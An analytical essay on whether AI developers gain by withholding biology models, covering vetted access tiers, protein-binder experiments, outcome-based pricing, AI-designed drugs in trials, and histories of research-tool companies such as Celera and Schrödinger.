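| Rosalind Academic Plan | Approved laboratories at US universities | Free places for laboratory members | No API |
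| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone who pays | The same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 | Safeguards block or limit risky biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Life scientists who pass verification | Fewer restrictions on biology research | Data kept for 30 days by default |

Because access is for "internal work only", a biotechnology company can use GPT-Rosalind to find its own drugs but cannot build it into software that it sells to other laboratories. This restriction makes it harder for unvetted people to reach the model through one of OpenAI's customers. It also stops small software companies from building scientific products on OpenAI's best model for that work.

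### What OpenAI's partners have found

Two experiments show what a developer can achieve when someone else supplies the laboratory. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an attempt to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this technique, scientists make proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and changing one can alter the effect of the others, so finding a cheap recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

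OpenAI connected GPT-5, a general model, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein, software checked that the robots could make them, and the laboratory ran the reactions and returned the measurements for the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. The cost of the protein fell from $698 a gram, the best earlier result, to $422, about 40% less.

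The team tested just one protein, a fluorescent one that is easy to measure, and people still had to handle materials and improve some procedures. An ordinary optimisation program might also have found part of the saving, given 36,000 attempts. Even so, the experiment bears directly on Anthropic's argument for having a laboratory, because OpenAI got a rapid loop of design and measurement by working with a company that already had the robots.

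The second experiment, from October 2026, used GPT-Rosalind to interpret results that other scientists had collected. Researchers working with the company PerturbAI and the California institute Scripps Research had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains, then measured which genes were active in about 7.7 million cells. Experiments like this produce far more unexpected effects than a team can easily look up one by one.

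Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents compared the effects with published research and organised them into a searchable atlas in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The researchers estimated that a similar review would take one person several months to a year, but they did not time anyone doing it.

They did compare the many agents with a single agent. In the largest comparison, the group of agents produced more than 700 references and the single agent produced 11. Experts who did not know which system wrote each report preferred the group's work in 75% of cases. These results are good evidence for dividing a large job among many agents, but they don't show that GPT-Rosalind was better than another model would have been, or that the explanations were right.

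One of those explanations concerned DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease. Disrupting the gene coincided with more activity in genes involved in making cholesterol, and GPT-Rosalind suggested that cholesterol transport might be involved. Scientists now have to test that idea. The system's value will depend on how many of its ideas pass such tests, and a fair evaluation would compare them with ideas that experts chose without it.

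OpenAI could not have done this work without PerturbAI's measurements. This is a practical reason to supply many scientists, who together have far more data and specialised knowledge than any developer could assemble. But OpenAI is also moving a little closer to drug development. It is a partner in a planned search for drug targets that will use PerturbAI's data, and on October 20 it bought Orchestra Bio, which makes software for coordinating drug programmes.

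### Paying the supplier by results

In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that licences, intellectual property agreements and prices tied to outcomes would let the company share in the value that AI creates in fields including drug discovery. On OpenAI's podcast she gave the example of a drug company that licenses the technology, makes a breakthrough and pays OpenAI a portion of the drug's sales. OpenAI still charges by use for ordinary access to GPT-Rosalind.

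Drug companies already pay other suppliers more when a drug candidate succeeds, through milestone payments, as in Isomorphic's deals, and royalties, which are a percentage of a drug's sales. Suppose a supplier would receive $5 million when a candidate enters Phase 1, $10 million when it enters Phase 3 and $50 million on approval. At the average success rates given earlier, a candidate starting preclinical tests would earn the supplier about $9.1 million on average, or 14% of the $65 million total for an approved drug.

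A small share of each drug's payoff can still add up across many customers. The riskier candidate in the earlier valuation had an 8% chance of producing a drug worth $4 billion, and owning it was worth $110 million after trial costs. A 2% share of the payoff would be worth only about $3 million today, so a supplier would need shares in roughly 37 such candidates to match that. But it would pay for none of the trials, and a developer with many drug companies as customers could plausibly get that many shares.

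Customers would have to agree to royalties, though. If OpenAI asked for 2% of a drug and Anthropic sold a similar model for the price of the tokens, most companies would choose Anthropic. Price competition could therefore eliminate royalties, as it could high token prices, unless the supplier offered something its rivals did not.

The two sides would also have trouble agreeing on what the model had contributed. Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk have all used products from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of them finds a drug after its scientists have consulted GPT-Rosalind about the target and Claude about the molecule, both developers could claim some of the credit. Checking those claims would require records that the drug company wants to keep secret. Nobody can rerun the programme without the models to see whether the scientists would have found the drug anyway.

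A contract could avoid this argument by paying for progress, regardless of who deserves the credit. That works well when the supplier designs the molecule, as Isomorphic does for its partners, but it is less fair when the model was one tool among dozens. A supplier paid for early results, such as each new binder, would also have a reason to pick targets that are easy to bind, whether or not they matter to patients. Approval is a much better measure, but the supplier might have to wait ten years to be paid.

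### Who gets left out

Checks on users tend to favour large, rich institutions. A drug company already has lawyers, security staff and people to fill in applications, while a small laboratory may do excellent, safe research without any of them. GPT-Rosalind's launch followed this pattern. Only business customers in the United States could get access, and the first partners included large organisations.

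OpenAI has since removed some of the obstacles. In June it opened applications to organisations worldwide and offered to manage a secure workspace for those without a large business contract. Its Academic Plan gives approved American university laboratories free places, and Rosalind Biodefense accepts applications from qualified groups anywhere. These changes suggest that a supplier can reduce the obstacles of money and paperwork without abandoning the checks.

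Programmes for vetted scientists don't remove the inequality in access. The free academic offer for GPT-Rosalind is only open to universities in the United States, and laboratories using it cannot connect the model to their own software through the API. Approval for one department doesn't cover another at the same university. Anthropic lets scientists apply for up to $50,000 in free credits for a project, but doesn't give researchers in that programme access to its nonpublic models.

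Scientists outside the United States also face the risk that a government may cut off their access. American export controls forced Anthropic to make Mythos 5 unavailable in 2026, and when the government relented, the company restored it first to some American organisations. A foreign laboratory could pass every check on its conduct and still lose the model in the middle of a project.

Altman's worry about concentrated power applies to vetted access too, since one company, sometimes with one government, decides which scientists to approve. Developers could reduce that power by publishing how many applicants they reject and why, and by letting an independent body hear appeals. Small laboratories would also benefit if developers shared a verification system, so that passing one developer's checks counted with the others.

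## Whether a privately held model finds better drugs

A developer gains by withholding a model only if the model finds drugs that the models on sale miss, and the developer can patent them before rivals catch up. Designing molecules must also be what limits drug discovery, because a company that already has plenty of good molecules gains little from a better way to design more.

### Anthropic's protein-binder experiment

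The best public evidence on the first point is a comparison Anthropic published in August 2026 between two Claude models: Mythos Preview, which was restricted, and Opus 4.8, which was on general sale. The task was to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), both models received a protocol of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third was scientific guidance, and the rest covered practical matters such as supervising sub-agents and spreading the computing budget over the available time. The protocol named the targets but did not specify where on each one a protein should attach. Claude researched the targets, chose the sites, installed public design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs for each target. People chose the targets, approved access requests, restarted crashed sessions,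 and ordered the proteins.

In one format, each model worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours. In the other, the models worked on one target at a time for 24 hours. Mythos Preview did this for every target, and Opus 4.8 for only three. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives the computing limits as 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for a 14-target session and 2,500 hours for a single target.

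Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Neither knew which model had produced which design, and they agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15.

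| Model and format | Computing budget | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 14 targets at once | $50,000 | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, 14 targets at once | $50,000 | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | $10,000 per target | 158 of 450 | 35.1% |

### How much the restricted model helped

In the direct comparison, Mythos Preview, the restricted model, produced 16 more binders than Opus 4.8, a lead of about four percentage points. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. That figure is probably too low, because it treats every design as independent when many were variants of the same basic structure. Anthropic ran each session only once and gave Opus 4.8 a higher reasoning setting than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may well be better at this task, but the experiment is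 too small to establish that.

Changing the format made a bigger difference. On the 13 targets common to both formats, Mythos Preview went from 104 binders to 143 when it worked on one target at a time. Those sessions had 2.8 times as much computing per target, so the gain could have come from the narrower task, the extra computing or both. Any customer can buy more computing and give a model one target at a time. Opus 4.8 might have gained less from the same change, but Anthropic did not run it on enough single targets to tell.

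The two models also succeeded on different targets. Only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, an inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks and that several expert groups had failed to design binders for. Twelve of its 90 designs worked, while all 60 from Mythos Preview failed. On latent GDF-8, an inactive form of a protein that limits muscle growth, 14 of Mythos Preview's 30 designs bound and none of Opus 4.8's 30 did. A company using only one of the models would have missed one of these targets in these tests. Shanehsazzadeh does not attribute the TNFα result to the models, because the sessions used different design methods. Eight of the 12 successful designs came from a single basic structure, so one lucky choice may explain most of the difference. The same caution applies to the GDF-8 result.

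On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, Mythos Preview's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning design from an earlier public competition when Adaptyv measured both together. Opus 4.8's best design was only about as good as the winning design. But Mythos Preview had a larger computing budget than Opus 4.8 because it made its design in a single-target session.

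Both models relied entirely on open-source programs to generate protein structures and predict which would bind. Claude chose among these programs, ran them and judged the results. This work can take a specialist weeks, but a customer using Opus 4.8 had access to all the same programs. Anthropic has also published the protocol and the designs.

### Claude against human designers

Anthropic compared Claude's hit rates with the 10–15% it described as typical in protein design. This baseline is weak because Anthropic calculated it from the overall results on Proteinbase, a public database of work by many teams on many targets. In Anthropic's own experiment, the hit rate ranged from 80% for one target to zero for another, so the choice of targets can easily matter more than the designer's skill.

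Adaptyv had already run public competitions or hackathons on six of the targets, using the same laboratory and type of test, which allows a better comparison. The comparison here combines the results of both Claude models.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
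| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The differences on the last two targets are small and could be due to chance. On the other four, Claude clearly did better than the competitors as a group, but they included non-experts and had different budgets. Claude's reading list also included reports or results from four of the competitions. Anthropic did not ask human experts to design binders with the same tools and budget, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that Claude would beat them. On TREM2, another group's automated workflow used a public design program and got nine binders from ten designs. Claude's ten top-ranked designs from each of its three TREM2 sessions did about as well.

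Later models have improved. Anthropic reported a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets for Mythos 5.1, but gave no result for a general model on the same targets. On the November protein-binder test, Mythos 5.2 led the general model, Opus 5.5, by only 2.5 points when Anthropic switched off Opus's safeguards. The restricted and general models therefore look close in capability, and the safeguards limit biologists outside the company more than that gap does.

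None of these proteins is a drug. Adaptyv Bio described them as "not real therapeutics", and nobody has tested whether they affect their targets in a useful way. Minibinders are also not a standard type of medicine. The experiment compares the models on one early step of drug discovery, and the gap between them might be larger in work that requires more scientific judgement.

### How quickly other groups catch up

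AlphaFold 3 is a good test of how long a lead in drug-design software lasts. Its paper came out in May 2024. One group released Boltz-1, an open model of the same kind, that November, and Boltz-2 in 2025. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 similar models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3 overall. Boltz-2 could also predict how strongly a molecule binds.

The remaining gap depends on the task. In Isomorphic's antibody test, Boltz-2 still trailed AlphaFold 3, at 2% against 17%. But some newer open models are better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting which designed proteins will bind. Shanehsazzadeh compared them on 3,532 designs, of which 391 were known binders, using a score that is higher when a model ranks real binders near the top. The best single open model scored 0.62 and AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55. Averaging three open models raised the score to 0.66. The comparison somewhat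 favoured the newer models, because Anthropic ran each of them five times and took AlphaFold 3's scores from an earlier study that used fewer attempts.

IsoDDE's lead in antibodies lasted about five months, until similar results were reported for an open model. Its lead on unfamiliar small molecules may last longer, since those results impressed outside researchers most.

Even five months could be enough to secure patents. In that time a developer could run two-day design sessions for hundreds of targets and test the best molecules, if it knew which targets to pursue.

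### The problem of choosing targets

Many drug researchers think that knowing what to target is harder than designing a drug to hit it. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials do bind to their targets, and they fail because the target was the wrong one. *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a Wall Street Journal column carried by the Hindustan Times, uses her analogy to question the price investors paid for a stake in Isomorphic.

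The same column cites Bruce Booth, an investor at Atlas Venture, who counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. He expects AI to make this crowding worse. If anyone can design a good binder in two days, more companies will design them for the targets they already trust. A company with a private model might make a slightly better drug than its competitors, but it would still have to share the market with them.

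ProMarket makes a related argument. A drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the idea about the disease is wrong, and AI has made much more progress on the first problem. Models can learn chemistry from known rules and large sets of measurements, but they have far less to learn from when scientists don't understand the disease. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis estimates that we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, according to newmoney's *Novartis*, a Greek account of his Financial Times interview. The number can only be a guess, but it helps explain why he expects slower progress in medicine than in programming.

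A better design model could still be very valuable for diseases where researchers are confident about the target but have no molecule that can reach it safely. MedCity News gives the example of GB-0669, a COVID antibody from Generate Biomedicines, which reached a target that earlier drugs could not and had positive Phase 1 results. A developer with a private model would do best to look for problems of this kind.

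### Using AI to choose targets and predict trials

AI may also help with the biology. Insilico Medicine says it used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Large drug companies are trying similar methods. Novartis' research and development heads say in *Smarter decisions at scale* that AI can help teams make sense of more data and reach decisions with fewer rounds of work. They expect many modest improvements to add up, which is plausible but hard to test from outside the company.

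Other companies use AI to predict which drugs will fail in trials. BioinvestGPT, a startup in Copenhagen, simulates patients who match a trial's entry rules and then models the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. Five of the first six were right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, which carries the Reuters story. The startup correctly predicted the failure of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, which had been expected to bring in up to $5 billion a year. It wrongly predicted that pelacarsen, a Novartis heart drug, would succeed.

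Making the forecasts in advance was the right way to test the method, because the model could not have learned the results. But someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so a few dozen more forecasts are needed. If the method works, it could save a lot of money. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, compared with the $8.4 billion invested in AI drug discovery in 2025. According to a McKinsey report cited by KSL, most of this investment goes to areas where AI already works well, such as designing molecules, and much less goes to the larger problem of proving that drugs work.

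A private model would not necessarily give its developer an advantage in work on drug targets and clinical trials. Better predictions may depend mainly on patient records, genetic data and the details of failed trials, much of which belongs to hospitals and drug companies. A developer might then gain more by sharing its model with them than by keeping it private.

### Narasimhan's forecasts

Despite his ties to Isomorphic and Anthropic, Narasimhan rejects the idea that AI will cure cancer within five to ten years. He told the Financial Times in November 2026 that AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight over the next decade. According to newmoney, up to two of the four years saved could come from the work before human trials, which now takes about four years. The rest would have to come from trials and the gaps between them.

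Hindustan Times and newmoney, both drawing on the Financial Times interview, report that he hoped 12% of drugs entering human trials would win approval. Compared with his starting point of 8%, that would mean 50% more new drugs from the same number of candidates. The 16% figure given earlier, which would be double his starting point, is less well supported.

Narasimhan's starting point is lower than some other estimates. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average at 12.5%, so a company could reach his target and still do no better than the average in their data. Anyone who later checks his forecast will need to calculate the "before" and "after" figures the same way.

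### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). This is weak evidence about whether the drugs work, because most have not had time to finish their trials. Boston Consulting Group counted 75 AI-developed drugs or vaccines that had entered trials (Fortune, 2025). If they do only as well as the average drug entering Phase 1, about nine will reach the market.

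The table lists some of the most closely watched candidates.

| Drug | Disease | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Awaiting an FDA decision |
| GB-0895 (Generate) | Severe asthma | In Phase 3 since December 2025 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | In Phase 3 since September 2026 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed to get past an early trial |

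Rentosertib has the most striking results. In a Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20 millilitres. The disease normally makes breathing steadily worse, so an improvement is encouraging. But the trial had only 71 patients across four groups, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. The Phase 3 trial will have 320 patients, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, and Insilico announced that the first patient received the drug on September 9.

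Zasocitinib is further ahead, but people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger's software, which combines machine learning with physics simulations of how molecules interact. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, told the Wall Street Journal that people had not heard about the drug "because we weren't calling it AI". IntuitionLabs evidently uses a narrower definition, because it calls rentosertib the furthest-advanced AI drug. Insilico's claim to have the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI also depends on definitions, since Generate's antibody entered Phase 3 nine months earlier.

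Nimbus found zasocitinib, the most advanced AI drug under the broader definition, with software that Schrödinger sells to other companies, so it did not need a private model. As Booth would predict, zasocitinib and GB-0895 are better molecules for targets that approved drugs had already shown to be useful. Such drugs can still help patients and make money, but they don't show that AI can find new ways to treat disease.

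AI drug companies have had several failures. Verge used AI to identify its ALS drug, and Bilodeau describes the result as one of the field's high-profile setbacks. Fortune reported that Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped three drugs in May 2025 to save money after merging with a competitor. A company may abandon a promising drug for financial reasons, so these are not all scientific failures. But ProMarket reports that Recursion also ended its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 because early signs that the drug worked did not last.

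Success rates by phase are also mixed. Dubach, a blogger, cites a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, compared with a historical 40–65%. The earlier IQVIA figures also showed an advantage in Phase 1 but none in Phase 2. AI seems to help companies design molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates, but there is little sign yet that it helps them choose treatments that work. Part of the Phase 1 advantage may come from companies choosing familiar targets with fewer safety problems.

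Even so, better molecules could make a considerable difference. Suppose the Phase 1 success rate rose from the average of 60% to 85%, and the later rates stayed the same. A drug entering Phase 1 would then have about a 17.6% chance of reaching the market, up from 12.5%. This 41% increase is close to the 50% that Narasimhan hopes for, and it wouldn't require any improvement in choosing targets. But it assumes that the additional drugs that pass Phase 1 would do as well as the others in Phase 2, and there have been too few drugs so far to tell.

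### A fair test of a private model

Anthropic could test how much a restricted model helps with design at fairly low cost. It would choose targets with no published binders, then give the restricted model, the best model on sale and a team of human experts the same programs and budget. Each would make several attempts, and outside laboratories would test the designs without knowing where they came from. To reliably detect a gap as small as the one in August, each model would need about 1,700 designs, more than four times as many as before. At the August budget, that would take about five 14-target sessions and $250,000 of computing per model, plus the laboratory work. The laboratories should also test whether the designs have the intended effect on living cells.

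A test of whether the private model finds better drugs would have to follow those drugs into trials in patients. The developer would randomly assign each disease on a list to a team with the private model or a team with the best model on sale. Each team would choose its own targets, so that the test included the harder part of the problem, and both would have the same budget for experiments and trials. The main result would be the share of drugs that succeeded in Phase 2. To detect an increase from 36%, the average, to 50%, each group would need about 190 drugs in Phase 2, more than twice the 75 that Boston Consulting Group counted across the whole field.

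## What happened to earlier toolmakers that developed drugs

Earlier toolmakers provide some evidence on whether the owner of a research tool can profit from drugs. Since the 1990s, several companies with an unusual tool have gone on to develop drugs. Some had sold access to databases of human genes, while others wrote software or built computers to simulate molecules. A few made a great deal of money from a drug, though the drug often had little to do with the tool.

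### Who profits from an invention

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) examined why companies that invent something often earn less from it than their imitators, suppliers or customers. He concluded that much depends on complementary assets, the other things a company needs to turn an invention into a product that people buy. EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented the CT scanner but lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment. For a drug, the complementary assets are mainly clinical trials, skill in dealing with regulators, manufacturing and a sales force.

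The inventor's share also depends on how easily others can copy the invention. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, which sets out the same framework, attributes this to the nature of the technology and the strength of legal protection. Patents often work worse in practice than in theory, but Teece made an exception for new chemical products. By this reasoning, the owner of a new molecule should be in a fairly strong position, while the owner of the software that helped design it should be in a weak one unless nobody else can build similar software.

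Complementary assets matter less if anyone can hire them at a competitive price. Contractors such as ICON run trials for a fee, and others manufacture drugs. It is harder to hire good judgement about which molecule to test and in which patients.

### Celera and the drug it gave away

Celera was founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome faster than the public Human Genome Project and sell subscriptions to the data. The public project gave its data away, and Celera's customer base eventually dwindled. In the financial year to June 2001, the company lost $186.2 million on revenue of $89.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder Venter Steps Down as President of Celera Genomics*. By then, investors were urging genomics companies to use their databases to find their own drugs.

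Celera could not design small-molecule drugs, as BioCentury's *Looking for more downstream deals* pointed out, so in 2001 it bought Axys Pharmaceuticals, which could. Axys had chemists, equipment and agreements with several large drug companies. Celera paid in shares worth $170 million to $177 million, depending on the report. Craig Venter, who had led the sequencing, left in January 2002 as the company looked for managers with experience in drug development. That June, Celera cut 132 jobs, 16% of its workforce, mostly in sequencing, data work, sales and administration, according to LabMedica's *Celera to Focus on Drug Discovery* (2002).

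The drug business lasted about four more years. Bouchie's *A Genomics Payoff?* reports that in early 2006 Celera had three compounds in Phase 1 and about $620 million in the bank. The company nevertheless chose to leave small-molecule drugs and concentrate on diagnostic tests. In April it sold several programmes to Pharmacyclics, a small Californian company, for $2 million in cash plus shares that BioWorld valued at $2.3 million to $4.6 million. Celera could also receive up to $144 million in milestone payments, and royalties in the mid- to high single digits, according to the two companies' announcement, *Pharmacyclics, Inc. Buys Drug Candidates From Celera Genomics*.

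The last programme on the list was a group of molecules that block BTK, an enzyme important to B cells, a type of white blood cell. One was ibrutinib, which Celera's chemists had made in 2005 as a laboratory tool for studying BTK. They did not consider it a possible drug because it binds permanently to its target, and most drug developers thought such molecules would be too toxic. Richard Miller, who then ran Pharmacyclics, called ibrutinib "just a chemical that they had in their refrigerator" in Dolgin's *Precision therapies take aim at non-Hodgkin’s lymphoma* (2018).

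Ibrutinib worked well in early trials against lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In 2011 Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, signed a deal worth nearly $1 billion to develop it with Pharmacyclics. The FDA approved the drug in late 2013, eight years after Celera made it. In 2015 AbbVie bought Pharmacyclics for $21 billion.

Celera's shareholders missed most of the gains from ibrutinib. Quest Diagnostics bought the company in 2011 for $670.8 million, or about $344 million after subtracting Celera's cash, according to BioCentury's *Royalty Pharma acquires ibrutinib royalties*. Two years later, before the drug had any sales, Quest sold the ibrutinib royalties alone for $485 million.

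Celera could easily have paid for ibrutinib's trials. In the valuation given earlier, the expected cost of trials and review for an average candidate is about $39 million, a small part of Celera's $620 million. But Celera lacked a reason to believe in the drug, and its database had not supplied one. In 1993, five years before Celera existed, scientists had linked BTK to an inherited shortage of B cells. Miller, an oncologist, knew of that disorder and reasoned that blocking BTK might also work against cancerous B cells.

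### Incyte, Millennium and Human Genome Sciences

Incyte, which started in 1991, sold a similar product but kept its best drug. Its main database, LifeSeq Gold, contained what the company called the world's most extensive information on human genes, according to BioWorld. Free public data undercut this business too. In 2001 Incyte hired a new chief executive, Paul Friedman, who had run drug research at DuPont, and he brought in many of DuPont's chemists.

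Incyte designed Jakafi, which blocks the related enzymes JAK1 and JAK2. In 2005, academic groups discovered that many patients with certain blood disorders have a mutation in JAK2. This gave Incyte a good reason to test the drug in one of those disorders, myelofibrosis, which scars the bone marrow. The FDA approved Jakafi in November 2011. Incyte built its own sales force in the United States and licensed the drug to Novartis elsewhere.

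By 2019 Incyte had yearly sales of about $2 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The newspaper's *Incyte is built to grow, says the company’s CEO* (2026) reports that Jakafi was still its top-selling drug in 2026, though the patent expires in 2028. Incyte is the clearest success among the database companies, but its first drug approval came ten years after Friedman arrived, and it did not return to an annual profit until 2015, about a decade after it closed the database business. That business seems to have contributed mainly money to the drug, along with a stock market listing.

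Millennium Pharmaceuticals, founded in 1993, sold research on genes and drug targets. In 1998 Bayer agreed to a five-year deal worth up to $465 million, under which Millennium would supply it with 225 targets. But Millennium wanted to sell drugs itself, and it bought most of what it needed. In 1999 it acquired LeukoSite for about $635 million in shares. LeukoSite owned Velcade, a cancer drug it had obtained a few months earlier by buying the small company that discovered it. The FDA approved Velcade in May 2003 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Millennium had meanwhile spent about $2 billion in shares on COR Therapeutics, which had a heart drug on the market and a sales force. Millennium's gene research helped pay for these purchases by raising its share price, but Velcade did not come from that research. Takeda bought Millennium for $8.8 billion in 2008.

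Human Genome Sciences has a better claim to have found a drug with its original tool. It started in 1992, and a year later the drug company SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for access to its gene database. Human Genome Sciences searched its data and found the gene for a protein, now called BLyS, that helps B cells survive. It then worked with Cambridge Antibody Technology to make an antibody against the protein. The antibody became Benlysta, which the FDA approved in March 2011 as the first new drug for lupus in more than 50 years.

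That was 19 years after the company started. Several of its other drugs had failed by then, including repifermin, a protein meant to heal wounds. GlaxoSmithKline, SmithKline Beecham's successor, had helped to develop Benlysta and pay for its final trials, and it bought the company in 2012 for about $3.6 billion. The database led to a new target and a useful medicine, but GlaxoSmithKline now earns the profits.

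### Schrödinger and the proceeds from zasocitinib

Schrödinger, which has sold software for designing molecules since 1990, is the closest precedent for an AI developer that wants to both sell a tool and own drugs. Its most valuable drug so far is zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now awaiting an FDA decision. Schrödinger developed the pill with Nimbus Therapeutics, a separate company that Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, and Bruce Booth of Atlas Venture set up in 2009 to design drugs with the software.

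Booth gives a candid history of the programme in LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022). The Nimbus team scored hundreds of possible targets, looking for good biology and a problem that computation could help solve. In 2011 they chose TYK2, an enzyme that genetic studies were beginning to link to autoimmune disease. The difficulty was blocking TYK2 without also blocking the very similar JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, which would raise safety concerns.

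At first they targeted the part of the enzyme that carries out its chemical reaction. They used a huge amount of computing power to predict how strongly different molecules would bind there, but achieved only modest selectivity because this site is so similar in all four enzymes. After several years they switched to a part of TYK2 with a more distinctive shape. This worked, and in November 2019 Nimbus applied to begin human trials. Computation mattered, but the early failure suggests that the choice of site mattered at least as much, as did investors who would pay for eight years of work before the first trial.

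Nimbus sold the drug to Takeda after a successful Phase 2 trial. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront and will pay another $1 billion if annual sales exceed $4 billion, and $1 billion more if they exceed $5 billion, according to BioPharma Dive. Schrödinger, which owned 3.8% of Nimbus, expected to receive $147.3 million of the upfront payment, or about 3.7%, in two instalments (Schrödinger, 2023). Nimbus's other owners, such as Atlas, had a claim on most of the rest. If Takeda made both later payments and Nimbus divided them in the same way, Schrödinger would get about $74 million more.

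Schrödinger, whose software helped design the $4 billion drug, received $147.3 million as an investor, less than 4% of the price. This was not obviously unfair, since others had paid for most of the research and trials. But it is only slightly more than the $135.8 million that Schrödinger lost in the first nine months of 2025.

Schrödinger has also tried to develop drugs itself. In November 2025 it decided to finish two Phase 1 trials and then stop taking new drugs into trials on its own. It expected this and earlier cuts to save about $70 million, according to its *Third Quarter Total Revenue of $54.3 Million, Software Revenue of $40.9 Million* (2025). It still discovers drugs, but now looks for other companies to test them.

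In September 2026, for example, it handed two early programmes to Tectora, a company it co-founded with two investment firms, in return for shares and possible milestone payments and royalties. Such stakes can pay off suddenly. Schrödinger made a rare profit of $6.0 million in the second quarter, largely because Eli Lilly bought Ajax Therapeutics, in which Schrödinger had a stake (Schrödinger, 2026). Schrödinger also earned a $10 million milestone payment from its work with Ajax. In the next quarter, it lost $37.7 million on revenue of $64.5 million, including $38.2 million from software.

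Farid argues that working on drugs shows Schrödinger how to improve its software, and that successful drugs persuade customers to buy more of it. Anthropic makes much the same case for its own programmes. Schrödinger's software sales have grown, which is consistent with Farid's claim. But after more than 35 years the whole company is worth less than $2 billion, according to the Hindustan Times column. Its author thinks this is because most of the value goes to companies that run trials and sell medicines.

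### D. E. Shaw Research, Recursion and Exscientia

D. E. Shaw Research kept its main tool, the Anton supercomputer, mostly for its own use. David Shaw, who had made a fortune with a hedge fund, turned to full-time scientific research in 2001. His group designed its own chips and built Anton to simulate how the atoms in a protein move. In 2010 the group published a simulation of a millisecond of a protein's motion, about 100 times longer than any earlier one. Academics could apply for time on one machine in Pittsburgh, but the group did not sell Anton to drug companies.

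D. E. Shaw Research used the machines for its own drug research and for a partnership with Relay Therapeutics that began in 2016. One of Relay's breast cancer drugs entered a Phase 3 trial in 2025. In 2022, about 20 years after the research began, D. E. Shaw Research licensed a drug for autoimmune diseases to Eli Lilly for $60 million upfront and up to $475 million in milestones. Even with hardware that nobody else had, it chose to hand over the promising drug before the expensive trials. D. E. Shaw Research is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether drugs have repaid the cost of the computers.

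Recursion and Exscientia relied more directly on AI. Recursion's automated laboratories photograph cells after switching off genes or adding chemicals, and the company uses models to search for drugs that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones. Exscientia used AI to design the molecules. Both companies went public in 2021. BioSpace reported that each company's shares had fallen by around 80% by August 2024, when the two agreed to merge. Exscientia had by then cut programmes, laid off staff and lost its chief executive. Its shareholders received about 26% of the combined company.

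The cuts continued after the merger. The three drugs that Recursion dropped in May 2025 were among five programmes it stopped or paused, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2025), and in June it laid off a fifth of its staff.

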